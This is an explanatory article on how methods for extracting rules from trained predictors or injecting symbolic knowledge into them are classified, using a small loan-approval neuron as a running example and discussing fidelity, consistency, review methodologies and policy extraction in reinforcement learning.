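# Classifying methods that extract rules from machine-learning predictors or inject knowledge into them

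## Extraction, injection and the example used throughout

Symbolic knowledge extraction methods start from a trained machine-learning model and produce rules, a decision tree or another readable description of how it behaves. Symbolic knowledge injection methods start from statements that people have written and use them to guide a model. Research on extraction, usually called rule extraction, goes back to the late 1980s, while most injection methods date from after 2010. The two families together include well over two hundred methods, and researchers have tried to classify them in several reviews.

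### A predictor small enough to check by hand

The model in both cases is a predictor, meaning a trained model that maps an input to an output. Choosing a class ("spam" or "not spam") is classification, and estimating a number (tomorrow's temperature) is regression. Most of the methods assume supervised learning, in which the training data pair each example with its correct output and an algorithm adjusts the predictor's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the correct ones. Neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees are all predictors, although a small decision tree hardly needs explaining.

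Suppose a bank records four facts about each loan applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (x1), savings (x2), a guarantor (x3) and an earlier loan (x4). Training on past cases has left it with a predictor that approves an application when

4x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 + x4 > 6

This is one of the simplest neural networks, a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The possible sums show that the weights alone can be misleading. Someone who looked only at the weights would probably conclude that three inputs count heavily and, wrongly, that an earlier loan helps a little.

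| How many of income, savings and guarantor the applicant has | Sum without an earlier loan | Sum with an earlier loan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | refuse |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | approve |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | approve |

No possible sum falls between 5 and 8, and the threshold lies in that gap. An earlier loan (x4) adds only 1, which is never enough to change the decision. The predictor therefore approves exactly those applicants who have at least two of the first three features. This covers eight of the sixteen possible applications.

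*Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) explains rule extraction with a network of the same kind as the loan predictor. It has five yes/no inputs, one of them idle, meaning that it has no effect on the output, and three if-then rules describe the network completely. The idle input has a weight of zero, so it is easy to spot. The loan predictor's idle input has a weight of 1, so it takes some arithmetic to find.

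### Why a network's knowledge is hard to read

Such arithmetic quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Craven and Shavlik wrote of networks with hundreds or thousands of weights, and *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) puts current ones at millions and even trillions. Multiple layers also make a network hard to interpret, because the units in the middle combine the inputs and later units combine those combinations. The effect of savings on the decision may then depend on income, or even change direction with it, so nobody can work out what one input does by looking at it alone. The middle units also may not match any concept a banker has a word for. A concept such as "insecure job" may exist only as a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. This is usually called a distributed representation.

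Researchers now disagree about how tangled the units are, at least in language models. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

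That helps anyone who wants to read single neurons, but a very long list of readable parts is still not a rule. The complaint that there are too many neurons has held up better than the complaint that each one is muddled. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The number of neurons needed also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

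### What makes a representation symbolic

Numbers are, strictly speaking, symbols too, so "symbolic" needs a definition. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for languages that both people and computers can interpret. They borrow a test with three conditions: the language must have a set of symbols, a grammar must allow people to combine them in possibly infinite ways, and every symbol and every grammatical combination must be able to carry a meaning.

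Ciatto and colleagues deny that arrays are symbolic, mainly because an array has a fixed size. The rule "Approve if the applicant has steady income and savings" is symbolic. A loan officer can add "unless the savings are borrowed", and the longer sentence still means something. The loan predictor instead receives an applicant with an income and a guarantor as the array (1, 0, 1, 0). Its designer gave the array four places, so there is nowhere to put an "unless".

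Their other reason concerns what the numbers mean. Each of the loan predictor's four inputs stands for something definite, so its representation is local. In a distributed representation, a single number means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. Ciatto and colleagues note that recent authors apply the word "sub-symbolic" to predictors that rely on distributed representations, and the loan predictor would barely qualify under that usage. It does qualify under the broader usage, which requires only that the knowledge lie in arrays of numbers, because everything it has learned is in four weights and a threshold.

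A symbolic description can still be hard to read. Stan and colleagues point out that how well people understand a set of rules depends on its size, its logical form and whether its terms have sensible names. A list of the eight applications that the loan predictor approves is symbolic, and so is the rule "at least two of income, savings and guarantor". Both describe the same behaviour, but most people would much rather have the rule.

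### Extraction and fidelity

Ciatto and colleagues define extraction as any algorithm that takes a trained sub-symbolic predictor and produces symbolic knowledge that reflects the predictor's behaviour with high fidelity. The predictor has already reached satisfactory performance before extraction begins. The extracted knowledge must also work as a predictor, so that a person or a program could apply the rules to a new loan application and expect the same answer as from the network. Rules or trees used this way are called surrogates, because they are readable stand-ins for the original predictor.

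Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the predictor agree. For a surrogate *s*, a predictor *p* and *n* test inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₙ,

$$\text{fidelity}(s,p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s(z_i) = p(z_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Take the crude surrogate "approve anyone with a steady income". It wrongly approves applicants who have an income but neither savings nor a guarantor, and it wrongly refuses those who have savings and a guarantor but no income. Each mistake covers two of the sixteen possible applications (with and without an earlier loan), so the fidelity is 12/16, or 75%. "At least two of the first three" scores 100%.

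The definition sets no number for "high", and the number one gets depends a good deal on which inputs go into the count. If only four in a hundred of the bank's real applicants fall into those awkward groups, the crude rule scores 96% on the bank's files, though nobody has touched the rule or the predictor. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore makes the choice of inputs part of the definition. (It also deals with predictors that put out a probability, where exact agreement is too much to ask. It averages the squared difference between the two outputs instead, so smaller is better.)

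Fidelity can also mislead when a predictor makes one decision far more often than the other. If it refuses 95 applicants in 100, a surrogate that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95% but is useless. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, records one remedy, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class. This surrogate would then score 100% on refusals and 0% on approvals.

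With sixteen possible inputs, one can check them all. Craven and Shavlik point out that any network with a finite number of possible inputs and a fixed set of classes can be described exactly by if-then rules, because in the worst case one could write a rule for every input. But forty yes/no questions give more than a trillion possible applications. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates surrogates that agree with the predictor on a finite set of instances from surrogates that provably equal it everywhere. Most are of the first kind, so a reported fidelity of 100% usually means only that the surrogate agreed with the predictor on every instance tested.

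Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which an output is correct. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad predictor is exactly as bad, and a surrogate with imperfect fidelity can be right where the predictor is wrong. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an early experiment that extracted decision trees from networks trained to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The networks were right on 90.6% of the test examples and the trees on 87.6%, but tree and network agreed on only 85.7%. With only two possible answers, either the tree or the network had to be right whenever they disagreed. The figures imply that the tree was right in nearly 6 of the 14 percentage points of disagreement. In those cases it classified the DNA correctly but misrepresented the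 network.

A surrogate can also be faithful and still predict poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to regression networks and found that several followed their network closely but predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. They had captured most of what the network did but missed what made it more accurate than the linear model. Fidelity is therefore the right measure for finding out what the bank's predictor does, but a poor guide to who repays loans.

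### Injection and consistency

Suppose a credit officer objects to the extracted rule because it approves people who have savings and a guarantor but no income. The bank then adopts a policy of refusing loans to anyone without a steady income. To build that policy into the predictor, the bank can use injection, which Ciatto and colleagues define as any algorithm that changes how a sub-symbolic predictor computes its outputs, so that it either derives them from given symbolic knowledge or keeps them consistent with it.

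For the loan predictor it is possible to do this by hand. Raise the weight on income from 4 to 7 and the threshold from 6 to 10, so that the condition for approval becomes

7x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 + x4 > 10

Without an income, the sum now reaches 9 at most, so the predictor refuses the application. With an income, either savings or a guarantor is still enough. The new predictor differs from the old one only on the two applications that broke the policy. Real methods have to get the same effect in networks far too large to edit by hand, for instance through the network's layout or its training. They may also turn the knowledge into numbers and feed them in alongside the ordinary data, which is what "computes them from" refers to in the definition.

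Consistency is how far a predictor's outputs respect the injected knowledge. Ciatto and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that guarantees loans to members of a minority whose income passes a threshold: the predictor should obey the rule, or at least break it as seldom as possible. They give no formula, and it isn't obvious which one to choose. The old loan predictor breaks the bank's policy on two applications. That makes it 87.5% consistent over all sixteen and only 75% consistent over the eight to which the policy applies. (Older work on rule extraction has another meaning for the word. In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), consistency is the degree to which rules from different training runs of a network give the same predictions.)

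Extraction takes in a predictor and produces knowledge, while injection takes in knowledge and produces a predictor. Fidelity and consistency both compare a set of symbolic statements with a predictor's outputs, but they differ in which of the two is treated as wrong when they disagree. A surrogate is wrong if it disagrees with its predictor, whereas a predictor is wrong if it disagrees with the policy that the bank injected. Both reviews describe running extraction and injection in a loop, which is roughly what the credit officer did by extracting a rule, correcting it and injecting the correction.

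Extraction and injection differ in timing and in the form the knowledge can take. Extraction comes after training, whereas injection comes before or during it. Ciatto and colleagues accept plain human-readable text as the product of extraction but advise against it for injection, because an algorithm has to process the injected knowledge and therefore needs it in a formal language.

### What a classification answers

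Someone at the bank choosing a method would need to know whether it is for inspecting the predictor or controlling it, and whether it needs the predictor's weights or only its answers to applications. They would also need to know what kind of data or knowledge the method accepts, and whether it returns a tree, a list of rules or something else. If they wanted to add a policy, they would need to know whether it enters through the network's structure, its training or its inputs. A classification records the answers to these questions for each method. Ciatto and colleagues write for data scientists choosing a method, researchers looking for gaps and developers who might write the software. Stan and colleagues also write for policy-makers, and they link the kinds of rules and traces that methods produce to the records that lenders and other firms must keep for auditors and regulators.

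## How the main classifications were built

Researchers had been extracting rules from neural networks for less than ten years when the first widely used classification appeared. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some form of explanation. To compare the techniques then on offer, they used five criteria:

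- Expressive power is the kind of rule that a technique can produce.
- Translucency is how far the technique looks inside the network.
- Rule quality has four parts, which *Understanding the data*, a set of notes on the subject, lists as accuracy, fidelity to the network, comprehensibility and consistency (here in the older sense of agreement between training runs).
- Computational complexity is how quickly the work grows as the network or the number of inputs grows.
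- Portability is whether the technique works on networks of other designs, or only on a type that needs its own special training.

The rule that the loan predictor approves anyone with "at least two of income, savings and guarantor" does well on most of these criteria. It is short, has perfect fidelity, and required looking at only four weights. It does worse on computation, because the method works out every possible sum, and the number of sums doubles with each yes/no feature the bank adds. The method also has poor portability, since a random forest has no such weights to read.

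Expressive power and translucency are criteria for sorting techniques into kinds, while quality and complexity are criteria for grading them. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) returned to the scheme after three years and called it the "ADT taxonomy", from the initials of the scheme's three authors. The sorting criteria are still in use, but later reviewers mostly dropped the grading ones.

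### Ten questions and 249 methods

Ciatto and colleagues began their 2024 review with ten research questions. Five concern extraction: which predictors it applies to, what input data it requires, what kind of knowledge it produces, which tasks it serves and how it works. Four cover the same points for injection, except input data. The last is about which methods come with runnable software.

They then ran five keyword queries on each of five search engines (Google Scholar, Scopus, SpringerLink, the ACM Digital Library and DBLP) and went through the first two pages of results for each search, fifty pages in all. They could usually tell from the title and abstract whether a paper described a method, surveyed existing methods or was irrelevant. They also followed the references in 11 earlier surveys to find more methods. In total, they found 132 methods for extraction and 117 for injection.

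Ciatto and colleagues say that they let the taxonomies emerge from the literature instead of imposing their own view. For extraction, they took three dimensions (task, translucency and shape) from earlier surveys, including the one from 1995. They added input data and expressiveness as new dimensions, although expressiveness was already on the 1995 list. For injection, they knew of no earlier scheme covering the whole field, so they derived four dimensions from the papers they reviewed.

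| Family | Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Translucency | pedagogical (uses only the predictor's inputs and outputs); decompositional (reads its internal parameters) |
| Extraction | Task | classification; regression |
| Extraction | Input data | binary; discrete; continuous; images; text; graphs |
| Extraction | Shape of the output | rule list; decision tree; decision table; knowledge graph (a web of facts linking one thing to another) |
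| Extraction | Expressiveness of the output | propositional (yes/no conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not"); M-of-N (at least M of N conditions hold); fuzzy (conditions can be partly true); oblique (conditions on weighted sums of features); triplets (single facts of the form subject, relation, object) |
| Injection | Input knowledge | logic formulae, from simple propositions to full first-order logic and including knowledge graphs; expert knowledge, such as physics formulae |
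| Injection | Strategy | structuring (build part of the network to mirror the knowledge); embedding (turn the knowledge into numeric input); guided learning (penalise violations during training) |
| Injection | Predictor | mostly kinds of neural network; also kernel machines and Markov chains |
| Injection | Purpose | manipulating symbolic knowledge; supporting learning |

Ciatto and colleagues expect parts of this scheme to age, and they mark each category as stable or contingent. Stable categories do not depend on time, while contingent ones follow research trends and may gain new members. Expressiveness, for example, is stable, but the list of rule types under it is contingent.

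That is a forecast, and the years since 1995 are a rough test of it. Translucency and expressiveness have lasted, which supports calling them stable. Some of the contingent statements were already out of date when they were written. Ciatto and colleagues write that no extraction method is currently designed for unsupervised learning, in which the training data don't include correct outputs. Yet their own table lists, under classification, a 2022 method by Barbado and colleagues for unsupervised anomaly detection.

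### From 50,000 records to 273 studies

Stan and colleagues covered a narrower subject but searched much more widely. They looked for papers published between January 2017 and June 2025 on symbolic methods that help to explain deep neural networks. A paper had to match at least one term from each of three groups, one about symbols ("logic", "rule", "decision tree"), one about networks ("neural", "deep learning") and one about explanation ("interpretable", "transparent"). Four databases returned 49,836 records, or 30,117 without duplicates.

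Stan and colleagues then made their largest cut by place of publication, keeping only papers from journals in the top quarter of the SCImago ranking for artificial intelligence and from conferences graded A* or A in the CORE ranking. That left 3,749 papers, about one in eight.

This was still too many to read, so they had software sort the papers into 58 topics by the similarity of their titles, abstracts and keywords. Within each topic they gave every paper a score:

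$$\text{score} = 0.55 \times \text{diversity} + 0.45 \times \text{centrality}$$

A paper has high diversity when no other paper in its topic is very similar to it, and high centrality when it lies close to the topic's average. They picked roughly the top 15% of each topic, 535 papers in all, of which 262 met the criteria. Peer reviewers pointed out 11 more. Of the final 273 studies, 79 are about extraction, 71 about injection and 123 about hybrids, meaning systems in which symbolic reasoning is part of computing each prediction.

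Stan and colleagues chose the weight of 0.55 by testing five values against ten key papers they had picked themselves, which is a small sample for tuning. When they compared the 535 selected papers with the rest, the selected papers were clearly more diverse, by a little over half a standard deviation, but no closer to the centre of their topics. Unusual papers probably tend to be at the edge of a topic, in which case the centrality term did little more than offset that tendency. The resulting selection is varied, so it is better suited to finding kinds of method than to counting them.

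The 273 studies are also a sample. About half of the 535 papers qualified. If the 3,214 unread papers qualified at the same rate, the same journals and conferences would contain nearly 1,600 more studies.

### A standard for taxonomies

Both teams explain how they worked, which is not a given. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, examined 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. In 30 of them they could find no stated method. They went on to define what a taxonomy is:

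$$T = \{D_i,\ i = 1,\dots,n \mid D_i = \{C_{ij},\ j = 1,\dots,k_i;\ k_i \ge 2\}\}$$

A taxonomy *T* is a set of *n* dimensions, and each dimension *D*ᵢ has at least two characteristics *C*ᵢⱼ. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics in a dimension must be mutually exclusive (no object has more than one) and collectively exhaustive (every object has at least one).

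Nickerson and colleagues add that a useful taxonomy is concise, has enough detail to tell objects apart, covers its field, can take in new kinds of object and explains something about the objects instead of only describing them. They regard these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. The 1995 scheme does well on that condition, at least judging by citations. The publisher of *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* counts 966 works that cite it, although a work can cite the scheme without using it.

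The 2024 scheme breaks the rule against overlap many times. At least 40 of the 117 injection methods have two strategy labels, such as embedding plus guided learning, and one extraction method has the entry "any" for both shape and expressiveness. Turning each category into a separate yes/no dimension would fix this, since a method could then have a "yes" in several. But the six types of input data and five types of rule would alone make eleven dimensions, and Nickerson and colleagues suggest seven, give or take two, as a possible limit for a whole taxonomy.

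Stan and colleagues say that extraction, injection and hybrid design can be combined, but their counts of 79, 71 and 123 add up to exactly 273, so each study is counted only once. Their percentages therefore don't show any overlap between the categories. Their subcategories also include "knowledge injection (other)" and "neural-symbolic (other)", which ensure that every study fits somewhere, but the label "other" doesn't explain anything about a method.

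Coverage is harder to test, because a gap shows only when someone brings an example from outside. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, an early survey by Baron, groups methods by whether they extract rules, automata or numerical information. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a limited number of states. Researchers were extracting automata from networks by 1992, but none of the four shapes in the 2024 scheme is an automaton. Stan and colleagues do include automata, under program and logic extraction. The gap is easy to fill, since Ciatto and colleagues treat their list of shapes as open, but it shows that deriving categories from a set of papers can miss things that an older survey had already found.

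### What the schemes lose without quality and cost

None of the ten questions behind the 2024 review concerns the quality of the rules or the computation needed to extract them, so neither could become a dimension of the classification. Fidelity remains only as an inclusion criterion, because the definition of extraction requires it to be high. The scheme omits computational complexity but partly covers portability, since pedagogical methods work with any supervised predictor in principle and the table names the type of predictor that each decompositional method needs.

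In the table, CN2, which Clark and Niblett published in 1989, has the same labels as a 2012 method by Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar and a 2021 method by Yedjour. All three are pedagogical, handle classification, accept discrete and continuous data, and return lists of propositional rules. The table does not show which of them gives the shortest list, which is the most faithful to the predictor, or how long each takes to run.

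Nickerson and colleagues recommend deciding who will use a taxonomy, and for what, before choosing its dimensions. Among Ciatto and colleagues' intended readers, data scientists choosing a method most need to know about its quality and the resources it requires. Omitting this information matters much less to researchers looking for gaps in the literature.

Leaving quality out is reasonable, though, because a method's quality depends on the predictor, the data and even, as with the bank's income-only rule, the choice of test inputs. A fair comparison would require running all the methods on the same tasks, but Ciatto and colleagues found working software for only 27 of the 132 extraction methods, and for 60 of the 117 injection methods.

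The same excuse does not apply to running time, because one can often tell from an algorithm's description how its running time will grow. For instance, querying the predictor on every possible application soon becomes impractical as features are added, whatever the bank's data look like. A column for running time would have been feasible, at least for fully described methods.

Stan and colleagues reintroduce quality by listing the benefits, challenges and limitations of each subcategory. Under rule extraction, for example, they note that compact rule sets miss unusual cases and that larger ones become unreadable. This warning is useful, but it applies to the whole subcategory, so it cannot help anyone choose between two methods within it.

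### Tree learners in a table of extraction methods

The first two entries in the 2024 review's table of extraction methods are CART, from a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues, and ID3, which Quinlan published in 1986. Both are standard algorithms for learning decision trees from data. Neither needs a trained predictor, although the review defines extraction as requiring one as input.

The likely explanation is that a tree learner can become an extraction method, depending on the data it learns from. If the bank trains ID3 on its records of who repaid their loans, the tree predicts repayment, and fidelity doesn't apply because there is no predictor to compare the tree with. To use ID3 for extraction, the bank replaces the repayment column with the loan predictor's decisions on all sixteen possible applications.

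At each step, ID3 picks the feature that most reduces the uncertainty about the answer. With eight approvals and eight refusals, the uncertainty starts at one bit. Asking about any one of income, savings or a guarantor lowers it to about 0.81 bits, while asking about an earlier loan leaves it at 1. The finished tree has five questions, none of them about an earlier loan, and always agrees with the predictor. The algorithm is the same as before, but here it has extracted rules from the predictor.

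Ciatto and colleagues seem to have had this second use in mind. They describe pedagogical methods as treating the predictor as an oracle to be queried, and their entry for CART links to PSyKE, a knowledge-extraction library, as well as to an ordinary machine-learning library. But the definition would cover any algorithm that learns readable rules from data, since it could learn them from a predictor's answers instead, and the table includes only some of these algorithms.

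The choice affects the counts. The table has 27 methods dated 1995 or earlier. At least nine of them, including CN2, Quinlan's C4.5 and Cohen's RIPPER, learn from data, and all nine are labelled "pedagogical". Excluding them lowers the pedagogical share of the early methods from 48% (13 of 27) to 22% (4 of 18). The review's finding that nearly half of all extraction methods are pedagogical therefore depends partly on what counts as extraction.

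### Why the shares depend on the search

Extraction makes up 53% of the methods in the 2024 review and 29% of the studies in the 2026 one. Part of the difference comes from the hybrid category, which the 2024 review does not have, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that extraction is in decline. Without the hybrids, extraction accounts for 79 of the remaining 150 studies in the 2026 review, which is also 53%.

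That match is probably a coincidence, because the two reviews cover different periods. The 2024 tables go back to the 1980s, and most of their extraction methods are from the 1990s to the 2010s. Counting only methods from 2017 onwards, the first year Stan and colleagues cover, leaves 40 for extraction and 67 for injection, which lowers extraction's share from 53% to 37%.

Search terms also affect which methods a review finds. Nearly half of the injection methods in the 2024 review use knowledge graphs as input. One of its five queries combined "embedding" with "knowledge graphs", among other terms, and one of the surveys whose references the reviewers followed is about embedding such graphs. Another query included neural networks and support vector machines but not random forests, and only a handful of the extraction methods in the table work on ensembles of trees. These proportions may well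 reflect the field, but the search would have pushed them in the same direction even if they did not.

The 2026 query required a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable", while the 2024 queries did not mention explanation. The 2026 search would therefore have missed any paper that injects knowledge into a network purely to make it more accurate and contains no such word. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses a different criterion and counts an approach as neurosymbolic only when symbolic structures with well-defined semantics take part directly in learning or inference. Read literally, this excludes most extraction methods, because they describe an existing network without changing it.

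Both teams acknowledge such problems. Ciatto and colleagues say that their taxonomies may need updating and that they may have missed papers with unexpected vocabulary. Researchers have used many names for extraction, from "rule extraction" to "knowledge distillation", and papers on injection seldom use the word "injection".

Stan and colleagues list as limits their English-only sources, their late starting date and a filter that may exclude innovative early work, although they report that dropping the filter did not change their qualitative conclusions. As an example of a paper their search could easily miss, they give Koh and colleagues' 2020 work on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict concepts with familiar names and then use them to produce the final answer. The work is central to the subject, but its database entries may have little connection with words like "symbolic",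 "logic" or "knowledge". Stan and colleagues did not check the references of the papers they found, which might have caught such cases, and leave this for future work.

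## What a method is for

Someone choosing a method will probably start with what they want to do with it. The credit officer in the loan example wanted to inspect the predictor and then change it. Ciatto and colleagues name several other purposes for both extraction and injection, but they classify only injection methods by purpose.

### Why people extract rules

Most people who extract rules do so to inspect a predictor. They may find a kind of input that it gets wrong, or one that it gets right for an unethical reason.

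Extraction also makes it easier to compare predictors. The hand-edited loan predictor differs from the original in one weight and the threshold, but a banker would learn very little from those numbers. The extracted rules are "at least two of income, savings and guarantor" and "income, plus savings or a guarantor". These make it easy to see that the predictors disagree about people who have savings and a guarantor but no income.

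A third use is merging what several predictors have learned, which Ciatto and colleagues consider possible if the rules share a format. A shared format is necessary but not enough, because the rules can still conflict. For example, the bank might take over a rival whose predictor approves anyone with a guarantor and an earlier loan. The bank's own predictor refuses people who have only those two things, so someone would have to decide which rule to apply.

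Finally, extraction can save people from writing a knowledge base by hand. For this purpose, good rules are ones that are true of the world, whether or not they match the predictor. In Craven and Shavlik's DNA experiment, the extracted tree was sometimes right where the network was wrong. Someone inspecting the network would count those cases as errors, but they make the tree a better source of knowledge about DNA.

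### The two aims of injection

The first aim is to manipulate symbolic knowledge. Both the input and the output are symbolic, and the network computes one from the other because it is faster than a logic program or handles noise better. The tasks are drawing inferences, retrieving information, filling gaps in a knowledge base and merging several knowledge bases. TransE (Bordes et al., 2013) is an example. Given a knowledge graph that places Turin in Piedmont and Piedmont in Italy, it learns an array of numbers for each place and relation, and uses them to score candidate facts that the graph lacks, such as "Turin is in Italy".

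The second aim is to support learning. The predictor performs an ordinary task, such as classification, and the knowledge helps with whatever is hard to learn from examples. KBANN, by Towell and colleagues (1990), builds a network from rules written by experts and then trains it on data, so the network doesn't have to learn those rules from the data. The credit officer's policy is another example of knowledge that supports learning.

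Ciatto and colleagues found the two aims about equally common, with manipulation slightly ahead. At least four methods in their table have both labels.

### Task, purpose and who decides

In their 2024 review, Ciatto and colleagues asked which AI tasks people can use each family of methods for. They sorted injection methods by the two aims above, and extraction methods by whether the underlying predictor does classification or regression. They say extraction methods serve only to inspect predictors, in which case purpose would not distinguish one from another. But earlier in the same review, they also recommend extraction for building knowledge bases.

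The task is still useful to record because it determines what the surrogate has to produce. In regression, if each rule gives one fixed number, the surrogate needs many rules to approximate a steadily rising output in steps. Most methods in the table handle only classification. At least 13 handle only regression, and five handle both.

The purpose of extracting rules depends almost entirely on the user. The bank could give the same tree to an auditor, compare it with a rival's tree, or print it in a manual for new loan officers, all without changing the algorithm. Leaving purpose out of the extraction scheme was therefore right, even if the stated reason was wrong.

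For injection, the purpose depends more on the method. A program that scores missing facts in a graph cannot approve loans without further work. Even so, injection methods are hard to classify by purpose. The table includes a method from Diligenti and colleagues (2017) and one from Xu and colleagues (2018) that both add a training penalty, take propositional logic and target convolutional networks (a type mostly used for images). It labels the first "manipulation" and the second "learning support", but its descriptions of the two methods don't explain the difference.

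### Extraction from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numeric reward. It learns a policy, which picks an action for every state and is now often a neural network. Ciatto and colleagues write that they know of no extraction method tailored to this kind of learning.

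That was already wrong in 2024. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) had presented VIPER, which turns a trained policy into a decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 34 works that build surrogates for policies, 17 of which use decision trees.

The 2024 review probably missed this work because its definition covers only supervised predictors and its queries looked for "rule extraction" and "knowledge extraction", not "policy extraction". One could defend its statement by arguing that a policy with a fixed set of actions is simply a classifier of states. Indeed, the review suggests that existing methods might work on such predictors, and VIPER grows its trees with CART, the first entry in the review's own table. But the rest of VIPER is specific to reinforcement learning:

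1. Run the trained network and record each state it meets and the action it takes.
2. Fit a tree to a sample of these records, chosen so that states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
3. Let the tree act, and record the states that it reaches. Look up what the network would have done in each, and add these records to the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best tree.

Step 3 comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER. It is necessary because a small mistake can take the tree into states that the network never visits, where the original records are no help. The weighting in step 2 is VIPER's addition. The weight of a state *s* is

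$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the network can expect from *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is what it can expect if it first takes action *a* and then carries on as usual. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. For an agent balancing a pole, it is small while the pole is upright and large when the pole is about to fall.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor-like example to show why fidelity, a surrogate's agreement with the original network, is not enough to judge it. With a limit of 30 steps, the network walks left, turns through a door near the end and collects a reward of 30. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the network at every step but one, but it misses the door and gets nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it reaches another reward worth more than 29. The useless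 surrogate therefore has much higher fidelity than the good one. For policies, researchers usually report the reward as well as fidelity for this reason.

The main experiment used the Atari game Pong, with the positions and movements of ball and paddle given as numbers instead of pixels. A game has 21 rounds, so scores run from −21 to 21, and the network averaged a perfect 21 over 50 games. After 80 repetitions with ten recorded games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21. DAGGER without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

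A tree of 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 possible endings. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot follow the computations of such deep trees themselves. Bastani and colleagues had another purpose, which is missing from the 2024 list. They wanted a policy whose properties a computer could prove. For the Pong tree, calculating how far the inputs could shift before the action changed took under three seconds per state. On a comparable neural network, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

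Trees have more trouble when actions are continuous, because the task is then regression and the staircase problem returns. One example is the half-cheetah task, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their tree to 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes. It scored 5,023 points, compared with 8,898 for their network, which was different from VIPER's and stronger. They suspect that the size limit caused the gap. On the simpler task of balancing a pole, their tree scored 488 out of 500.

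Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, end each rule in a linear formula, so that the action can change smoothly with the state rather than in steps. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two such rules did as well as the network. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends policy extraction to several agents acting at once by adapting VIPER. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train the readable policy on experience collected earlier. They tried this on financial trading, among other tasks.

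### Whether injection makes transparency unnecessary

According to Ciatto and colleagues, extraction makes a predictor less opaque, whereas injection aims at "bypassing the need for transparency". A predictor that has been injected with trusted knowledge behaves more predictably, so there is less reason to inspect how it works.

The loan predictor makes one of two decisions on each of sixteen possible applications, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible predictors. The policy of refusing anyone without a steady income fixes the decision on eight applications, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 predictors. Injecting the policy therefore rules out more than 99% of them. But one of the remaining 256 refuses everybody, and another approves only applicants with a steady income who have had an earlier loan. Both obey the policy, so the bank still has to examine its predictor to find out which of the 256 it has.

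If the bank's knowledge settled all sixteen cases, there would be no need to inspect the predictor, but the bank could then apply the knowledge directly and would hardly need a predictor. Injection is most useful when the knowledge is partial, and partial knowledge does not cover all of the predictor's behaviour. The knowledge may also be wrong. Stan and colleagues warn that enforcing incomplete or badly specified rules more strictly can make a predictor less accurate.

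A weaker form of the claim is reasonable. If the bank's only worry is lending to people without an income, and it can be sure the policy holds, it can stop worrying without understanding the rest of the predictor.

### The 2026 advice on choosing

Stan and colleagues recommend extraction for someone who needs to show reasons to an auditor or regulator and cannot retrain the predictor. They recommend injection when certain properties must hold by construction, and a hybrid when the system has to record its reasoning as it runs.

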